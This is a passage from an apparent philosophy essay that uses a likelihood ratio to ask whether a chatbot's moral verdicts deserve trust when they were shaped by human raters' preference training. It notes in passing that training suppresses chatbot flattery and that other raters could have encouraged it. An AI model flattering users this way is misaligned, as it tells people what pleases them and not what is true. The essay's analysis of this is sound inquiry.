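$$L = \frac{P(\text{verdict} \mid \text{raters favour it})}{P(\text{verdict} \mid \text{raters oppose it})}$$

For a model that began at 90 percent, a weak push gives an *L* of 95/81, or about 1.2, and a strong push gives about 17. Someone who hears one answer from the chatbot without knowing which way the raters leaned should multiply the odds that the raters favoured that answer by *L*. When *L* is close to 1, the answer contains almost no information about what the raters thought, so learning whether they were wise or foolish would barely change how much the answer should be trusted.

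A developer who says that preference training was too slight to corrupt a chatbot's values therefore can't also cite that training as the reason to trust them. The raters saw the chatbot condemn such lies and let the verdict stand, but that is little reason to trust the verdict, because if the training was that weak, the verdict would probably have survived their disapproval too.

The raters' opinions might still be evidence. If a hundred thoughtful people say that the woman's lie was wrong, she has some reason to believe it, whatever caused the chatbot to agree. Shafer-Landau similarly argues that beliefs produced by brainwashing can still be plausible if evidence that doesn't depend on the brainwashing supports them. But the woman's support comes from the hundred people, and she would learn more by reading their answers than by asking the chatbot.

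The influence of preference training varies in strength. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' model, it seems to account for much of the suppression of flattery, and other raters could have encouraged flattery instead. Where the influence is that strong, it matters a great deal who made the comparisons and why they chose as they did. The quality of the raters may determine whether a chatbot tells the woman something she would rather not hear or tells her that everyone lies to their sister now and then.
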